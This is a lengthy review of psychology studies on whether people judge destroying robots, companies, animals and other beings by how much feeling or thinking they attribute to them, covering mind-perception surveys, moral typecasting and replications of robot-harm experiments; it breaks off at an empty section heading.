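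In their own studies, Tang and Gray held the facts constant and varied whether the organisation or its members came first. For example, some people would read about "Bon Appetit, which is owned and operated by Anne, Ben, and Charlie", and others about "Anne, Ben, and Charlie, who own and operate Bon Appetit". In the first experiment, both versions named all three owners and gave the misfortune an outside cause, so that participants wouldn't blame the business for being badly run. Across the studies, people felt more empathy when the members came first. They also saw the misfortune as more unfair and put more effort into helping. Tang and Gray attribute the difference in empathy to how humanlike the organisation seems.

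This change of word order seems unlikely to alter anyone's considered view of whether a restaurant has experiences. It more likely directs attention to the owners, Anne, Ben and Charlie, who plainly do. That is compatible with the hypothesis that people care about beings they think can feel, but here those beings are the owners, not the restaurant. In the dismantling comparison, people might therefore object more to dissolving a company simply because the story mentions its people first.

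Descriptions of groups also differ in how often they mention the groups' members. Tang and Gray counted references in 59 newspaper articles about the US Supreme Court and found that about 70% were to the court and 30% to its justices. On the websites of 61 small breweries in New York State, the proportions were roughly reversed. So readers may care more about a brewery closing than about a court being abolished partly because they have read more about the brewery's staff.

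### Giving rights to companies and ants

Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan approached the question through legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and sue. In their 2022 paper "Corporate Insecthood", people rated the average corporation about as person-like as an ant. Ratings varied widely between organisations. In examples published in Harper's Magazine (2022), Pfizer was level with a houseplant, Amazon with an ant, Disney with a bird and Doctors Without Borders with a dolphin.

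Most people would probably rather step on an ant than kill a dolphin. They may well also rather dissolve Amazon than Doctors Without Borders, but mainly for the sake of the charity's patients. The result of the missing experiment comparing conscious-seeming agents with group agents could therefore depend heavily on which organisation its designers choose.

According to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*, Strohminger and Jordan also tried to change how much mind people see in companies by asking some participants to argue that corporations have minds. These participants were then willing to grant corporations more than one additional right on average. In a follow-up experiment, drawing attention to ants' mental and moral qualities also increased the legal personhood that people gave them.

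The researchers changed what participants believed, or at least what they had just argued, but the results are evidence about minds in general rather than consciousness in particular. One participant argued that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle although no single employee does, which concerns knowledge, not pleasure or pain. The same is true of the mission statements that Strohminger and Jordan showed to almost 600 people. Companies seemed more like persons when they claimed to think deeply and solve problems creatively than when they wrote about algorithms and automation. If anything, these results suggest that seeming clever also gives a company some standing, at least in law.

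Corporations also seem more like people when they seem good. The researchers had ratings of Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson from before the pandemic, and later surveyed more than 1,000 people about them. Corporations in general lost some of their perceived personhood during the pandemic, but Ethical Systems reports that introducing a vaccine helped these two resist the trend. A vaccine doesn't make a drug company more capable of suffering, so people may have granted it more personhood because they approved of it.

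Legal rights are also a poor measure of whether people care about a company for its own sake. People can want companies to be able to sign contracts because it is convenient for customers and staff. A right not to be dissolved would come closer to the moral concern in the dismantling comparison, but it is hard to tell from the number of rights someone grants whether they would include that one.

### What else differs between a robot and a company

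If participants judged dismantling a robot that seems to feel to be much worse than dissolving a company, at least six differences between the two cases besides apparent consciousness could have contributed.

| Difference | Likely effect on judgements about dissolving the company | How a story could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's members survive its end | Less wrong | Use a group whose parts have no lives of their own |
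| Courts and owners routinely break up companies | Less wrong | Put both agents somewhere with no relevant law or custom |
| People can re-form a company | Less wrong | State that both endings are permanent |
| The company has no body | Less wrong, because there is no violence to picture | Give both agents bodies, or make both software |
| Staff may lose their jobs | More wrong | Use a group with no staff |
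| People distrust companies | Less wrong | Use an unfamiliar group with no history of bad behaviour |

Most of these would exaggerate the effect of attributed feeling, because they make dissolving the company seem more acceptable. Harm to staff works in the opposite direction. Participants who rated the two endings as equally wrong might still think that the robot mattered more for its own sake, but also be counting the employees' losses as a reason not to dissolve the company. A null result would therefore be as hard to interpret as a large difference.

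Participants may think about the staff even if the story doesn't mention them. Phelan and Waytz describe Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's theory that moral judgement follows a template with an intentional agent and a suffering patient. On this theory, people who perceive one look for the other. A participant who reads that a ruthless investor has dissolved a company may therefore look for someone who suffers and think of its workers. It would help to ask participants who, if anyone, the act wronged.

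Dismantling a robot and breaking up a company may not be equivalent either. Diamantis (2022), in *Corporate Identity*, notes that companies routinely exchange parts, split, merge and change owners, which makes it hard to say when one company has become another. If a court splits a company in two and both halves keep their staff and products, some people will think the company has ceased to exist and others that it survives as both halves. A robot can raise similar puzzles if someone can rebuild it from the same parts or restore its memory from a backup. But most people probably imagine physical destruction when they read that a robot was dismantled, and mainly legal and administrative changes when they read that a company was broken up.

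People can also object to destroying things that they don't think feel anything. Phelan and Waytz give the example of pollution, which seems wrong mainly because it harms an environment that isn't sentient. Someone might regret the closure of a 300-year-old publisher, like the demolition of a cathedral, as the loss of something valuable. A single question about how wrong it is to destroy something can't separate this kind of objection from concern for a moral patient. The experimenters would also need to ask whether the ending was bad *for* the robot or *for* the company.

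### Separating feeling from being a group

The feeling robot and the unfeeling company differ in two ways: whether the agent seems to feel, and whether it is an individual or a group. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences with a two-by-two design, which would add stories about an individual that doesn't feel and a group that does.

An experiment could test this with a story in which surveyors on a distant moon find an abandoned mining system that plans its work and repairs itself. Half of the participants read that the system is one large robot, and the other half read that it is a swarm of a thousand small robots that make decisions together but cannot think or feel individually. In each half, some participants read that the system as a whole feels pleasure and fear, and the rest read that it has no experiences. In all four versions, the system plans equally well, and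 the surveyors can take it apart painlessly, permanently and without its knowing beforehand. Participants rate how wrong it would be to take the system apart from 1 to 7.

The averages below are invented. They show two results that would look identical to a researcher who ran only the first and last versions.

| Version | Invented result A | Invented result B |
|---|---|---|
| Single robot, feels | 5.8 | 5.8 |
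| Single robot, doesn't feel | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Swarm, feels | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Swarm, doesn't feel | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In both columns, the feeling robot scores 2.9 points higher than the unfeeling swarm. In result A, feeling raises the rating by 2.4 points for the single robot and 2.0 for the swarm, an average of 2.2. Being a single robot instead of a swarm adds 0.9 points when the system feels and 0.5 when it doesn't, an average of 0.7. The two averages add up to the 2.9-point gap, so feeling accounts for about three quarters of it. In result B, feeling adds only 0.6 points, while being a single robot adds 2.3. The hypothesis would fit result A well and result B badly.

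A third possibility is that feeling matters for individuals but hardly at all for groups, so the feeling swarm scores about the same as the unfeeling one. This could mean that people don't care about a group's feelings, or that they didn't believe the swarm had any, despite the story. Asking participants whether they believed the story would help distinguish these explanations, but researchers shouldn't simply exclude everyone who didn't. More people would probably doubt the feeling swarm than the feeling robot, so the participants left in each condition would no longer be comparable.

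Detecting small differences of this kind also takes many participants. In result A, feeling matters 0.4 points more for the single robot than for the swarm. If ratings within each version have a standard deviation of 1.5, the study would need about 440 participants per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cooley and colleagues had about 80 per version in their bankruptcy study.

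The swarm has some advantages over a company. It has no employees who would lose their jobs, no shareholders and no history of overcharging customers. It also avoids a problem suggested by *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, which found that people see less mind in a group's members when they see more in the group. If participants were told that a company itself could suffer, they might take its employees' suffering less seriously, and the two changes could cancel out. The disadvantage is that people may see the swarm as one machine with a thousand parts and not as a group. A fuller study would repeat the design with a human organisation, despite these complications, and check whether the results agree.

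It would also matter which conscious states the swarm was described as having. Wyrwa reports experiments in which attributing some conscious states to something made people see it as *less* of a moral patient, so people might rate a swarm that enjoys its work quite differently from one that merely sees colours.

No published study appears to have used this design to ask about destroying an agent. Rai and Diermeier came close when they compared sympathy for an individual with sympathy for a company, and they found that the gap closed when Google seemed more humanlike. But they don't appear to have included an individual that people thought couldn't feel, so it is difficult to tell how much of the sympathy for the bankrupt entrepreneur came from his capacity to suffer and how much from his being one identifiable victim.

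## Do people protect beings that feel, beings that think, or both?

People probably protect both, although feeling seems to count for more. This matters for the comparison between a robot and a company because people think of companies as capable planners. If people protect a being from destruction because it can think, even when it can't feel, a company should get some of that protection too.

### Thirteen characters and two factors

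Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people to compare 13 characters two at a time. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that communicates through its gaze, facial expressions and babbling; none was a company.

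Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or remembering things, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of the capacity. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, about 100 for each capacity or judgement.

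Gray and her colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together. The characters that people thought could feel hunger were mostly the ones they thought could feel fear, so one score can replace both ratings with little loss of information. Two such scores captured nearly all the differences in the 18 ratings. The first, Experience, was most closely tied to hunger, fear and pain, and the second, Agency, to self-control, morality and memory. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

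The paper reports that Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and Agency for 8%. These percentages describe the factors before rotation, a step that redraws them so that each capacity lines up mainly with one factor. Before rotation, the first factor mostly separates characters with more mind of any kind from those with less. The loadings in the paper's supplement, which show how closely each capacity follows each factor after rotation, imply that Experience and Agency then each account for just under half of the variance. None of these percentages measures how much people care about feeling or thinking.

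The loadings also show that Experience differs slightly from phenomenal consciousness. One of the 18 capacities was consciousness, which Gray and colleagues defined for respondents as "having experiences and being aware of things". It loaded 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency, where 1 would be a perfect match, while pain loaded 0.89 and 0.41. Respondents may have taken "being aware of things" to include understanding them, which would increase the loading on Agency. But a study that measures Experience by asking about hunger and pain may miss part of what people mean when they call something conscious.

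### Reluctance to harm and the wish to save

Across the 13 characters, reluctance to harm correlated 0.85 with Experience and only 0.26 with Agency. Squaring these correlations shows that Experience accounts for 72% of the variation in reluctance and Agency for 7%. The pattern was the opposite for punishment. If two characters had each caused a death, people thought the one with more Agency deserved more punishment.

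The wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both Experience and Agency, but Gray and colleagues do not report the two correlations separately. They give only a range, from 0.38 to 0.72, which also covers liking a character, wanting to make it happy and thinking that it has a soul, so it is unclear whether Experience or Agency mattered more for rescue. The lower figure is also weak evidence of any link, because with only 13 characters, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in five if there were no real relationship.

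The wording of the questions makes the contrast harder to interpret. For the question about destruction, respondents imagined an event that would destroy all traces of two characters and chose which one to save. Someone could save the girl rather than the dog and still think it very wrong to kill the dog. One of the characters was the respondent, and many people would save themselves for reasons that have little to do with minds. For the question about harm, respondents chose which character they themselves would find more painful to harm, so their answers partly measured squeamishness.

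Even so, researchers who measure moral concern by judgements about dismantling can't assume that those judgements reflect only perceived feeling. In comparisons with a company, perceived thinking could hide part of the effect of feeling. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of perceived Experience makes destruction seem one point worse and each point of perceived Agency makes it seem half a point worse. If the robot scores 5 for Experience and 2 for Agency, and the company scores 1 and 6, destroying the robot would seem 4 points worse because of the difference in Experience but 2 points less bad because of the difference in Agency. A researcher who attributed the remaining 2-point gap to feeling alone would underestimate its effect by half.

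### Evidence from six countries

The respondents to the 2007 survey were mostly white and Christian, and nearly two thirds were women. For *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing Across Six Diverse Cultures*, Jaeger and Bosten (2026) recruited a much more varied sample of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. They compared perceived sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) with other perceived abilities, including agency (the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships). In every country, perceived sentience had the strongest relationship with moral standing.

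The link between feeling and moral concern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the West. The participants were all users of the online platform Toloka, so they were probably more urban and better educated than most people in their countries, but that alone is unlikely to have produced the same result six times. The survey is less informative about destruction, because moral standing is about whose welfare and interests matter, and many people think that a cow's welfare matters a great deal but see nothing wrong with slaughtering it painlessly.

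A capacity can also be the best predictor of moral standing without being the only thing people care about. Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026), in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, used direct questions and moral dilemmas to ask 1,493 participants about the minds and moral status of various entities. Judgements of consciousness and moral status were strongly associated, but participants granted moral status to some entities they didn't think were conscious and denied it to some they thought were conscious. Distinct groups of participants made these decisions in different ways, so the average may describe few of them well. According to the researchers' website, *Minds Matter*, a follow-up with 350 people replicated the key findings.

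### Experiments on monkeys and aliens

Surveys of familiar beings can't easily separate thinking from feeling, because the beings that seem cleverest usually also seem able to feel the most. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, ran experiments to test whether each capacity matters when the other is taken into account. According to Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Sytsma and Machery treated Agency as higher intelligence, including language, creativity and a sophisticated culture with things like music and poetry, which is far more than the ability to plan.

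In the first experiment, participants objected more to lethal research on monkeys if the monkeys had Experience, while Agency made no difference. This is what the phenomenal stance would predict, and it agrees with the 2007 findings on harm.

Sytsma and Machery then asked whether it was acceptable for humans to experiment on the population of a newly discovered alien race. This time, participants objected more if the aliens had Agency, and Experience made no difference. In a further experiment about lethal research on a single alien, Agency mattered again, and Experience also had a small effect.

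Sytsma and Machery conclude that people judge moral standing by two independent cues (their "two-source hypothesis"). They think this also explains why utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer emphasise the capacity for pain and pleasure, while Kant and his followers emphasise rationality. Each tradition, on their hypothesis, has built a theory on one of the two cues.

It is easier to see why recognising a being's pain might lead people to protect it than why recognising its intelligence would. Theriault and Young suggest that people feel obliged to take a rational being's aims seriously. If a rational adult complains of mistreatment, others should either act on the complaint or have a good reason not to. They are less obliged to respond to a child who complains about having to eat broccoli. This could explain why people object to painless killing, since a being that understands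 death can object to it in advance.

Participants may have assumed that the intelligent aliens had feelings whatever the story said, because it is hard to imagine a species that writes poetry but feels nothing. If so, part of the apparent effect of Agency in the alien results came from attributed experience. A company is different, because people can learn that it plans its product launches years ahead without imagining that it has an inner life.

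The lack of an effect of Agency in monkeys is also weaker evidence than it seems, because participants know that monkeys' intelligence is limited and wouldn't believe a story that made them much cleverer. *Animal Images Database* reports that when Jared Piazza and colleagues varied the capacities to think and to feel separately, both made people more inclined to say that an animal deserved moral consideration. So Agency can probably matter for animals too.

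Theriault and Young propose that Experience may matter more for individuals than for groups, since it had an effect for one alien but not for the population. That would fit the idea that people judge a robot by its feelings and a company by something else. But a population of aliens is a collection of beings that each have a mind, not a group agent, so participants could object to killing them without attributing a mind to the population as a whole. A story about experiments on a whole people may also make participants think of genocide, or of the loss of that people's music and poetry.

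### The debate at Valladolid

Sytsma and Machery also draw on a debate in Valladolid, Spain, in 1550 and 1551. The humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquest and subjugation of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, and the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas opposed it. Sepúlveda opened with a three-hour speech to a panel of theologians and officials, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. He used Aristotle to argue that these peoples were "natural slaves" who could not govern themselves. Las Casas replied by pointing to their civilisations, languages and laws.

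Neither side based its argument on whether indigenous people could suffer. Theriault and Young also quote a papal bull that called indigenous people "truly men" because they could understand the Catholic faith and wanted to receive it. Theriault and Young take this as evidence that moral standing can depend on rationality.

But the two men may have ignored suffering because they agreed that indigenous people felt pain, so neither had anything to gain by arguing about it. The dispute was also about who could rule whom, and the capacity for self-government is naturally relevant to that question. Sepúlveda compared indigenous people to children and to women, whom many Europeans of the time thought unfit to govern but still wrong to kill. The debate therefore shows that people have linked reason to freedom from subjugation, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they link reason to protection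 from death.

### Killing painlessly and torturing

Comparing torture with painless killing separates cruelty from destruction more directly. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 149 people in the United States and Canada to compare two sadists. One shoots random victims in the head, killing them instantly and painlessly, and the other tortures random victims briefly and lets them go. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average answer was 3.0 when the victims were animals and 4.5 when they were people.

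In their second experiment, 161 students in Britain made the same kind of comparison for 11 animals, including ants, and 11 kinds of people, including accountants. They also rated how well each could think and feel. Killing seemed worse relative to torture the more a student thought the victim could think, and less bad the more they thought it could feel. Students judged torture clearly worse than killing for a baby, a child and a person with a severe mental disability, whom they saw as having less Agency than the other people.

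This fits the idea that Agency matters more for destruction than for cruelty, but the effect was modest. On a six-point scale, each extra point of Agency moved the answer 0.21 points towards killing being worse, so going from a victim that can't think at all to one that thinks extremely well would move it only about 0.8 points. The first experiment found that killing people was seen as worse than torturing them, but here students thought torture was worse for seven of the 11 kinds of people and had no clear preference for the other four.

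A single scale that runs from torture to killing also can't show which of the two judgements Agency affects. Myers and colleagues note that people think beings with more Agency can endure pain better. If so, a victim's intelligence may make torture seem less bad without making killing seem worse.

They avoided this problem in a third experiment with 163 students, each of whom judged either only killings or only torture. The students read about criminals who had each captured a victim. For each pair of victims, they said which criminal they would rather stop, which act was worse, which criminal was more evil and which deserved more punishment. The table shows the average ratings of the victims' minds, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average condemnation of each act. A positive condemnation score means that students tended to condemn the act more when it was done to that victim than to the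 others.

| Victim | Agency | Experience | Torture | Painless killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.21 | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 3.65 | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Octopus | 3.11 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Cow | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Pigeon | 2.45 | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.66 | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Students rated ants as slightly better thinkers than pigeons but less able to feel, and they condemned killing ants much less. In the full analysis, perceived Experience strongly predicted condemnation, which rose by about 0.46 points for each extra point of Experience. Agency added almost nothing once Experience was taken into account. These results count against the view that people judge killing largely by how well the victim can think.

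Ratings of Agency and Experience correlated at 0.82, so their effects are difficult to separate with only seven kinds of victim. Two of the four questions about Experience asked about empathy and complex emotions such as guilt, which most people would think require considerable intelligence. Some of the effect attributed to Experience may therefore be due to Agency.

People also judged killing a human to be worse than the ratings of mind alone would predict, but whether the victim was human made little difference to judgements of torture. Myers and colleagues attribute this to speciesism, a preference for humans simply because they are human. Experiments by Caviola and colleagues (2020) give that explanation some support. In dilemmas about sacrificing a few victims to save more, people were more willing to harm animals than humans, even when told that the animals could think and suffer more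 than some humans. But in the third experiment by Myers and colleagues, the person was also the only victim that could write a will or plan a retirement. The five-point Agency scale hardly captures that difference, since an orangutan scored 4.2 on it, so some of the apparent speciesism may be respect for a kind of thinking that the scale didn't measure.

### Perceived minds and judgements about murder

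In the doctoral dissertation *Murdering and Murderable Minds*, LaTourelle (2022) concludes that perceived mind cannot explain some important moral intuitions, including those about unjustifiable killing. The experiments included a trolley problem with driverless cars and a series of judgements about killings, with beings including men, androids, bears and trees as both killers and victims. LaTourelle tested whether the Agency and Experience that participants saw in these beings predicted judgements about matters such as murder, wrongdoing and punishment.

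LaTourelle explores the alternative that people have an innate template for who counts morally, which they fill in as they grow up. The dissertation uses the saying "my right to swing my fist ends where your nose begins" to distinguish a moral rule from the beings it covers. A Mr. Potato Head toy has a nose, but the rule doesn't cover it. If children learn directly that people are covered and toys are not, they may never need to work out which have the right kind of mind.

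This is a serious challenge, but murder is an unusual test case. The word normally applies when one person unlawfully kills another. Someone could think that a bear feels a great deal and that shooting it is terrible, and still not call it murder. Judgements about murder may therefore depend on whether the victim is human, even if judgements about how bad a killing is depend on the mind people perceive in the victim.

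LaTourelle also analysed each kind of being separately. This tests whether participants who see more mind in a bear, say, object more to killing it than other participants do, not whether people object more to killing a bear than to felling a tree. It can miss an effect when nearly everyone agrees about a being's mind. For example, almost everyone thinks an ordinary man can think and feel, so differences in how they rate his mind can't explain much about why they object to killing him.

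### How much thinking adds

The evidence that thinking protects a being from destruction is strongest for intelligent aliens and weakest for animals. One explanation is that people care little about ordinary cleverness and more about whether a being has a language, a culture or a conception of its own future. People see most animals as lacking these, so they would distinguish between animals mainly by their capacity to feel. This would explain why Agency mattered for aliens with music and poetry but not for the seven victims in the table, of which only the person clearly has these abilities. The explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit the studies in which Piazza and colleagues found an effect of thinking in animals.

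Work on wrongdoers suggests that Agency also matters for human adults. In the first study by Khamitov and colleagues, 60 Americans read about a man who worked in retail, gave to charity, or mugged people at night. Across this and five other studies, one of them about a corporation, people attributed less Agency to those who did harm and thought them less worthy of protection. In mediation analyses, the lower Agency accounted for part of the loss of moral standing.

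But people may simply not want to protect a dangerous being. *Cruel nature* reports four studies about animals, which found that a harmful disposition mattered at least as much for moral standing as the capacity to feel or to think.

If Agency gives any protection, it should give more to a company than to a robot that feels but can barely plan. If people still think it much worse to dismantle the robot, a general respect for thinking can't be the reason. They might, however, respect a kind of thinking that a company lacks, such as understanding that one will cease to exist and not wanting to. Researchers could test this by describing two robots that feel equally little and plan equally well, only one of which has asked its owners to leave it running.

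## Does attributed feeling cause concern, or does concern cause the attribution?

Experiments have found that people care more about a creature if they read that it can feel, and that they also see more feeling in it if they have a reason to care. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) mentions hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that someone beheaded in Philadelphia in 2015. Many people expressed sympathy for it on social media. They may have felt sorry for hitchBOT because they already thought it could suffer, or the attack may have led them to think so.

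### Four studies of a two-way link

Jack and Robbins tested both directions in 2012. In their first two studies, they varied the description of a creature's mental capacities and measured participants' moral concern. Concern depended mainly on whether participants attributed experience to the creature, and less on whether they attributed agency. In the other two studies, they varied moral concern and measured how much mind participants attributed. More concern led participants to attribute more mind, and the increase was larger for feelings and awareness than for thoughts and free will.

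Phelan and Waytz call this a bidirectional coupling, meaning that each judgement strengthens the other. Someone who reads that a robot can feel becomes more concerned about it, and the added concern makes the robot seem to feel a little more. Concern and attributed feeling needn't keep growing without limit, because each increase can be smaller than the one before.

In the last two studies, ratings of feeling rose more than ratings of thinking, which counts against the idea that participants who care about a creature simply rate it favourably on everything. Ratings of thinking also rose, so a general favourable bias may still account for part of the effect.

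Other researchers have also found that attributed mind affects concern. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) changed how much mind people consciously attributed to a robot, which changed how acceptable they found abusing it. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports that people became less willing to harm animals for human benefit when they perceived more Experience in them. Wieringa and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had read about a bug-shaped robot's preferences and experiences hesitated more before hitting it with a hammer. This experiment is unusually close to a judgement about destruction, although a personal story could also make a robot more likeable.

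### Why a correlation can't separate the two effects

The table shows three invented populations. In each, other influences on concern and on attributed feeling are independent and equally strong.

| Population | Concern added by a point of attributed feeling | Attributed feeling added by a point of concern | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling causes concern | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Concern causes attribution | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
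| Both | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A researcher who only surveyed these populations would find the same correlation in all three. In the third, people who attribute one more point of feeling show 0.60 points more concern on average, nearly twice the true effect of 0.33. Mediation analysis relies on this kind of estimate, so it would exaggerate how much of an effect on concern is due to changes in attributed feeling.

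Random assignment can solve the problem. Suppose a story directly adds one point of attributed feeling in the last population. After the feedback settles, attributed feeling has risen by 1.125 points and concern by 0.375. Dividing the rise in concern by the rise in attributed feeling gives the true effect of 0.33, as long as the story affects concern only through attributed feeling. A story that also makes the robot more likeable would violate that condition.

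### Harming a robot, a corpse or a patient

The best-known evidence that moral judgement affects attribution comes from five experiments by Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner, published in 2013 as *The Harm-Made Mind*. In one, participants read about a nurse who either deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state or did her job satisfactorily. Those who read about the harm attributed more mind to the patient. Harm had the same effect when the victim was a corpse or a "highly complex social robot" called George, which a scientist stabbed with a scalpel. According to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013), participants attributed hunger, self-control and the ability to plan to these victims, as well as pain.

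The fifth experiment, about a fully conscious woman named Sharon, had the opposite result. Participants who read that her boss physically abused her attributed less mind and less capacity for pain to her than participants who read that he behaved normally.

Ward and his colleagues drew on moral typecasting, a theory that Gray and Wegner proposed in *Moral typecasting* (2009) and that underlies Gray and Schein's template of agent and patient. In this theory, people attribute thought to the doer, whether he helps or harms, and feeling to the recipient, and find it hard to see the same individual in both roles at once. Gray and colleagues went further and argued that perceiving minds in this way is the essence of moral judgement.

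On this theory, a scientist who deliberately stabs George looks like a wrongdoer, so readers look for a victim, and George is the obvious candidate. George would have to feel the stabbing to be its victim, so readers become more inclined to think he can feel.

Sharon's result is harder to explain because, as a victim of abuse, she should have seemed more able to feel pain, not less. Ward and his colleagues suggest that people dehumanise victims who plainly had minds to begin with, while victims without minds seem to gain them. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, point out that scale limits may also matter. Sharon's ratings were probably already so high that harm could hardly raise them, but that wouldn't explain why they fell. The theory therefore needs a second process that works against the first, and researchers can only draw firm predictions from it if they say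 in advance which victims each process applies to.

### Repeating the experiment with robots

Wieringa and colleagues ran two close replications of the robot experiment, with 429 and 677 participants, and published their plans beforehand. They told half the participants that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and the other half that he had no emotional abilities. In the first replication, George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, either regularly re-oiled his circuits or stabbed a scalpel into his sensors because he envied George's creator. In the second, Dr Richardson was himself George's creator, and harmed George because he was bored with maintaining him. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that George could feel pain.

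| Replication and description of George | Pain rating, unharmed | Pain rating, harmed |
|---|---|---|
| First, shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| First, no emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Second, shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Second, no emotional abilities | 1.34 | 1.57 |

Harm raised the ratings by about 0.3 points (roughly 0.2 standard deviations) in the first replication and 0.4 points (roughly 0.3 standard deviations) in the second. The smallest effect in the original experiments was 0.38 standard deviations. Every average was well below the midpoint of 4, so harm mostly made people deny George's pain less firmly. The description of George had two to three times as large an effect, adding 0.8 points in the first replication and 1.0 in the second.

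Harm had no overall effect on how much mind participants saw in George across a wider range of capacities. In the mediation analysis, harm raised attributed mind through perceived pain but also lowered it directly. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot at the same time, but the same result could arise without two opposing processes. Harm raised the pain ratings, and people who saw more pain also tended to see more mind, so attributed mind would be expected to rise too. It didn't, and the difference appears in the analysis as a negative direct effect. Perhaps the story made pain more plausible without changing how participants judged George's other capacities.

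The same experiments give some reason to doubt the effect of attributed feeling on concern. Participants attributed considerably more capacity for pain to the George who showed emotions, but they did not clearly think it worse to stab him. The difference was in the expected direction both times, but it was small and not statistically significant (p = .079 and .082). Most participants doubted that even this George could feel pain, which may be why his show of emotions hardly affected their condemnation. They may also have been judging Dr Richardson's character, since they thought him much less kind and helpful in general if he harmed the robot.

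Küster and Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. Each of their 253 participants saw one face, either human or robotic, with or without a burn. A hand pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. People attributed more experience to the face when it had a burn. Averaged over the taser and the flower, ratings on a seven-point scale rose from about 2.1 to 2.4 for the robot and from 4.1 to 4.9 for the human. They found no sign of the reversal that Ward and his colleagues had reported with Sharon. The increase looked larger for the human, but the difference between the increases was not statistically reliable.

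Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no reliable difference to attributed experience. This doesn't refute moral typecasting, because a face being given a flower is also a recipient. In a vignette study by Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, people attributed more mind to a robot when they imagined actively helping it. But Küster and Swiderska had no picture without a hand, so they couldn't tell whether being threatened or given a flower raised attributed experience at all. The burn clearly did raise it, possibly without arousing concern first, because burnt skin looks like living tissue, which people generally expect to hurt.

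### What else the stories change

Adam Arico criticised the research behind moral typecasting in 2012. According to Phelan and Waytz, he argued that a few confounds (other differences between the conditions) explained the results better and more simply than the theory did. Ward and his colleagues published their experiments a year later, but the same kind of objection applies to them.

In the story about George, one group reads about a man oiling circuits and the other about a man stabbing sensors. Circuits and oil draw attention to George as a machine, while sensors suggest that he can detect what is happening to him. Jack and Robbins found some evidence for their earlier idea that it is hard to see something as both a mechanism and a feeling being. If so, reading about the oiling may have led people to attribute less feeling to the unharmed George, even if the stabbing did not lead them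 to attribute more to the harmed one. A better control would damage the same sensors by accident.

Ward and his colleagues compared intentional with unintentional harm, and Wieringa and colleagues report that unintentional harm did not have the same effect on attributed mind. This makes it less likely that mentioning damage is enough to produce the effect. But readers may also learn something about the victim from a deliberate attack. People don't usually take revenge on things they think can't suffer, so a reader may conclude that Dr Richardson, who knows George well, thinks George can suffer. The reader could sensibly infer this without caring about George.

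These experiments show that a story about harm can raise attributed pain, but they don't quite show that concern raises it. Jack and Robbins designed their last two studies to vary concern itself, so those studies address its role more directly.

### When people see less mind

If moral judgement shapes how much mind people attribute to others, it should sometimes lead them to attribute less. The clearest example involves meat. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated a 2012 experiment in which people attributed less mind to an animal after learning that it would become food. The drop was 0.30 standard deviations in the replication, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.37, and 0.40 in the original. People learn nothing new about what a cow can feel from hearing that someone will eat it, so the most likely explanation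 is that people who want to eat meat are more comfortable thinking that the animal has less of a mind.

Robots that do wrong may also seem to have less mind than robots that help. Moral typecasting predicts that a villainous robot will seem a capable thinker, because it is the one acting. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested this with written stories, pictures and short animations, with 112 to 129 participants each time. They conclude that people consistently attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones.

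The details are less clear. In the pictures, an elderly man was about to fall. A robot that attacked him with a club averaged 2.7 out of 7 for Experience, and one that reached out to him averaged 3.4. But a robot that did nothing averaged 2.4, so kindness seems to have raised the ratings more than violence lowered them. In the written stories, participants attributed less Agency and consciousness to a robot that attacked the man than to one that merely failed to support him. But they didn't rate the attack as significantly more intentional than the failure to support him, with averages of 2.9 and 2.4 on a seven-point scale. They may have thought the attacking robot was broken, and a broken robot plausibly has less Agency.

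### Asking about a dismantled robot

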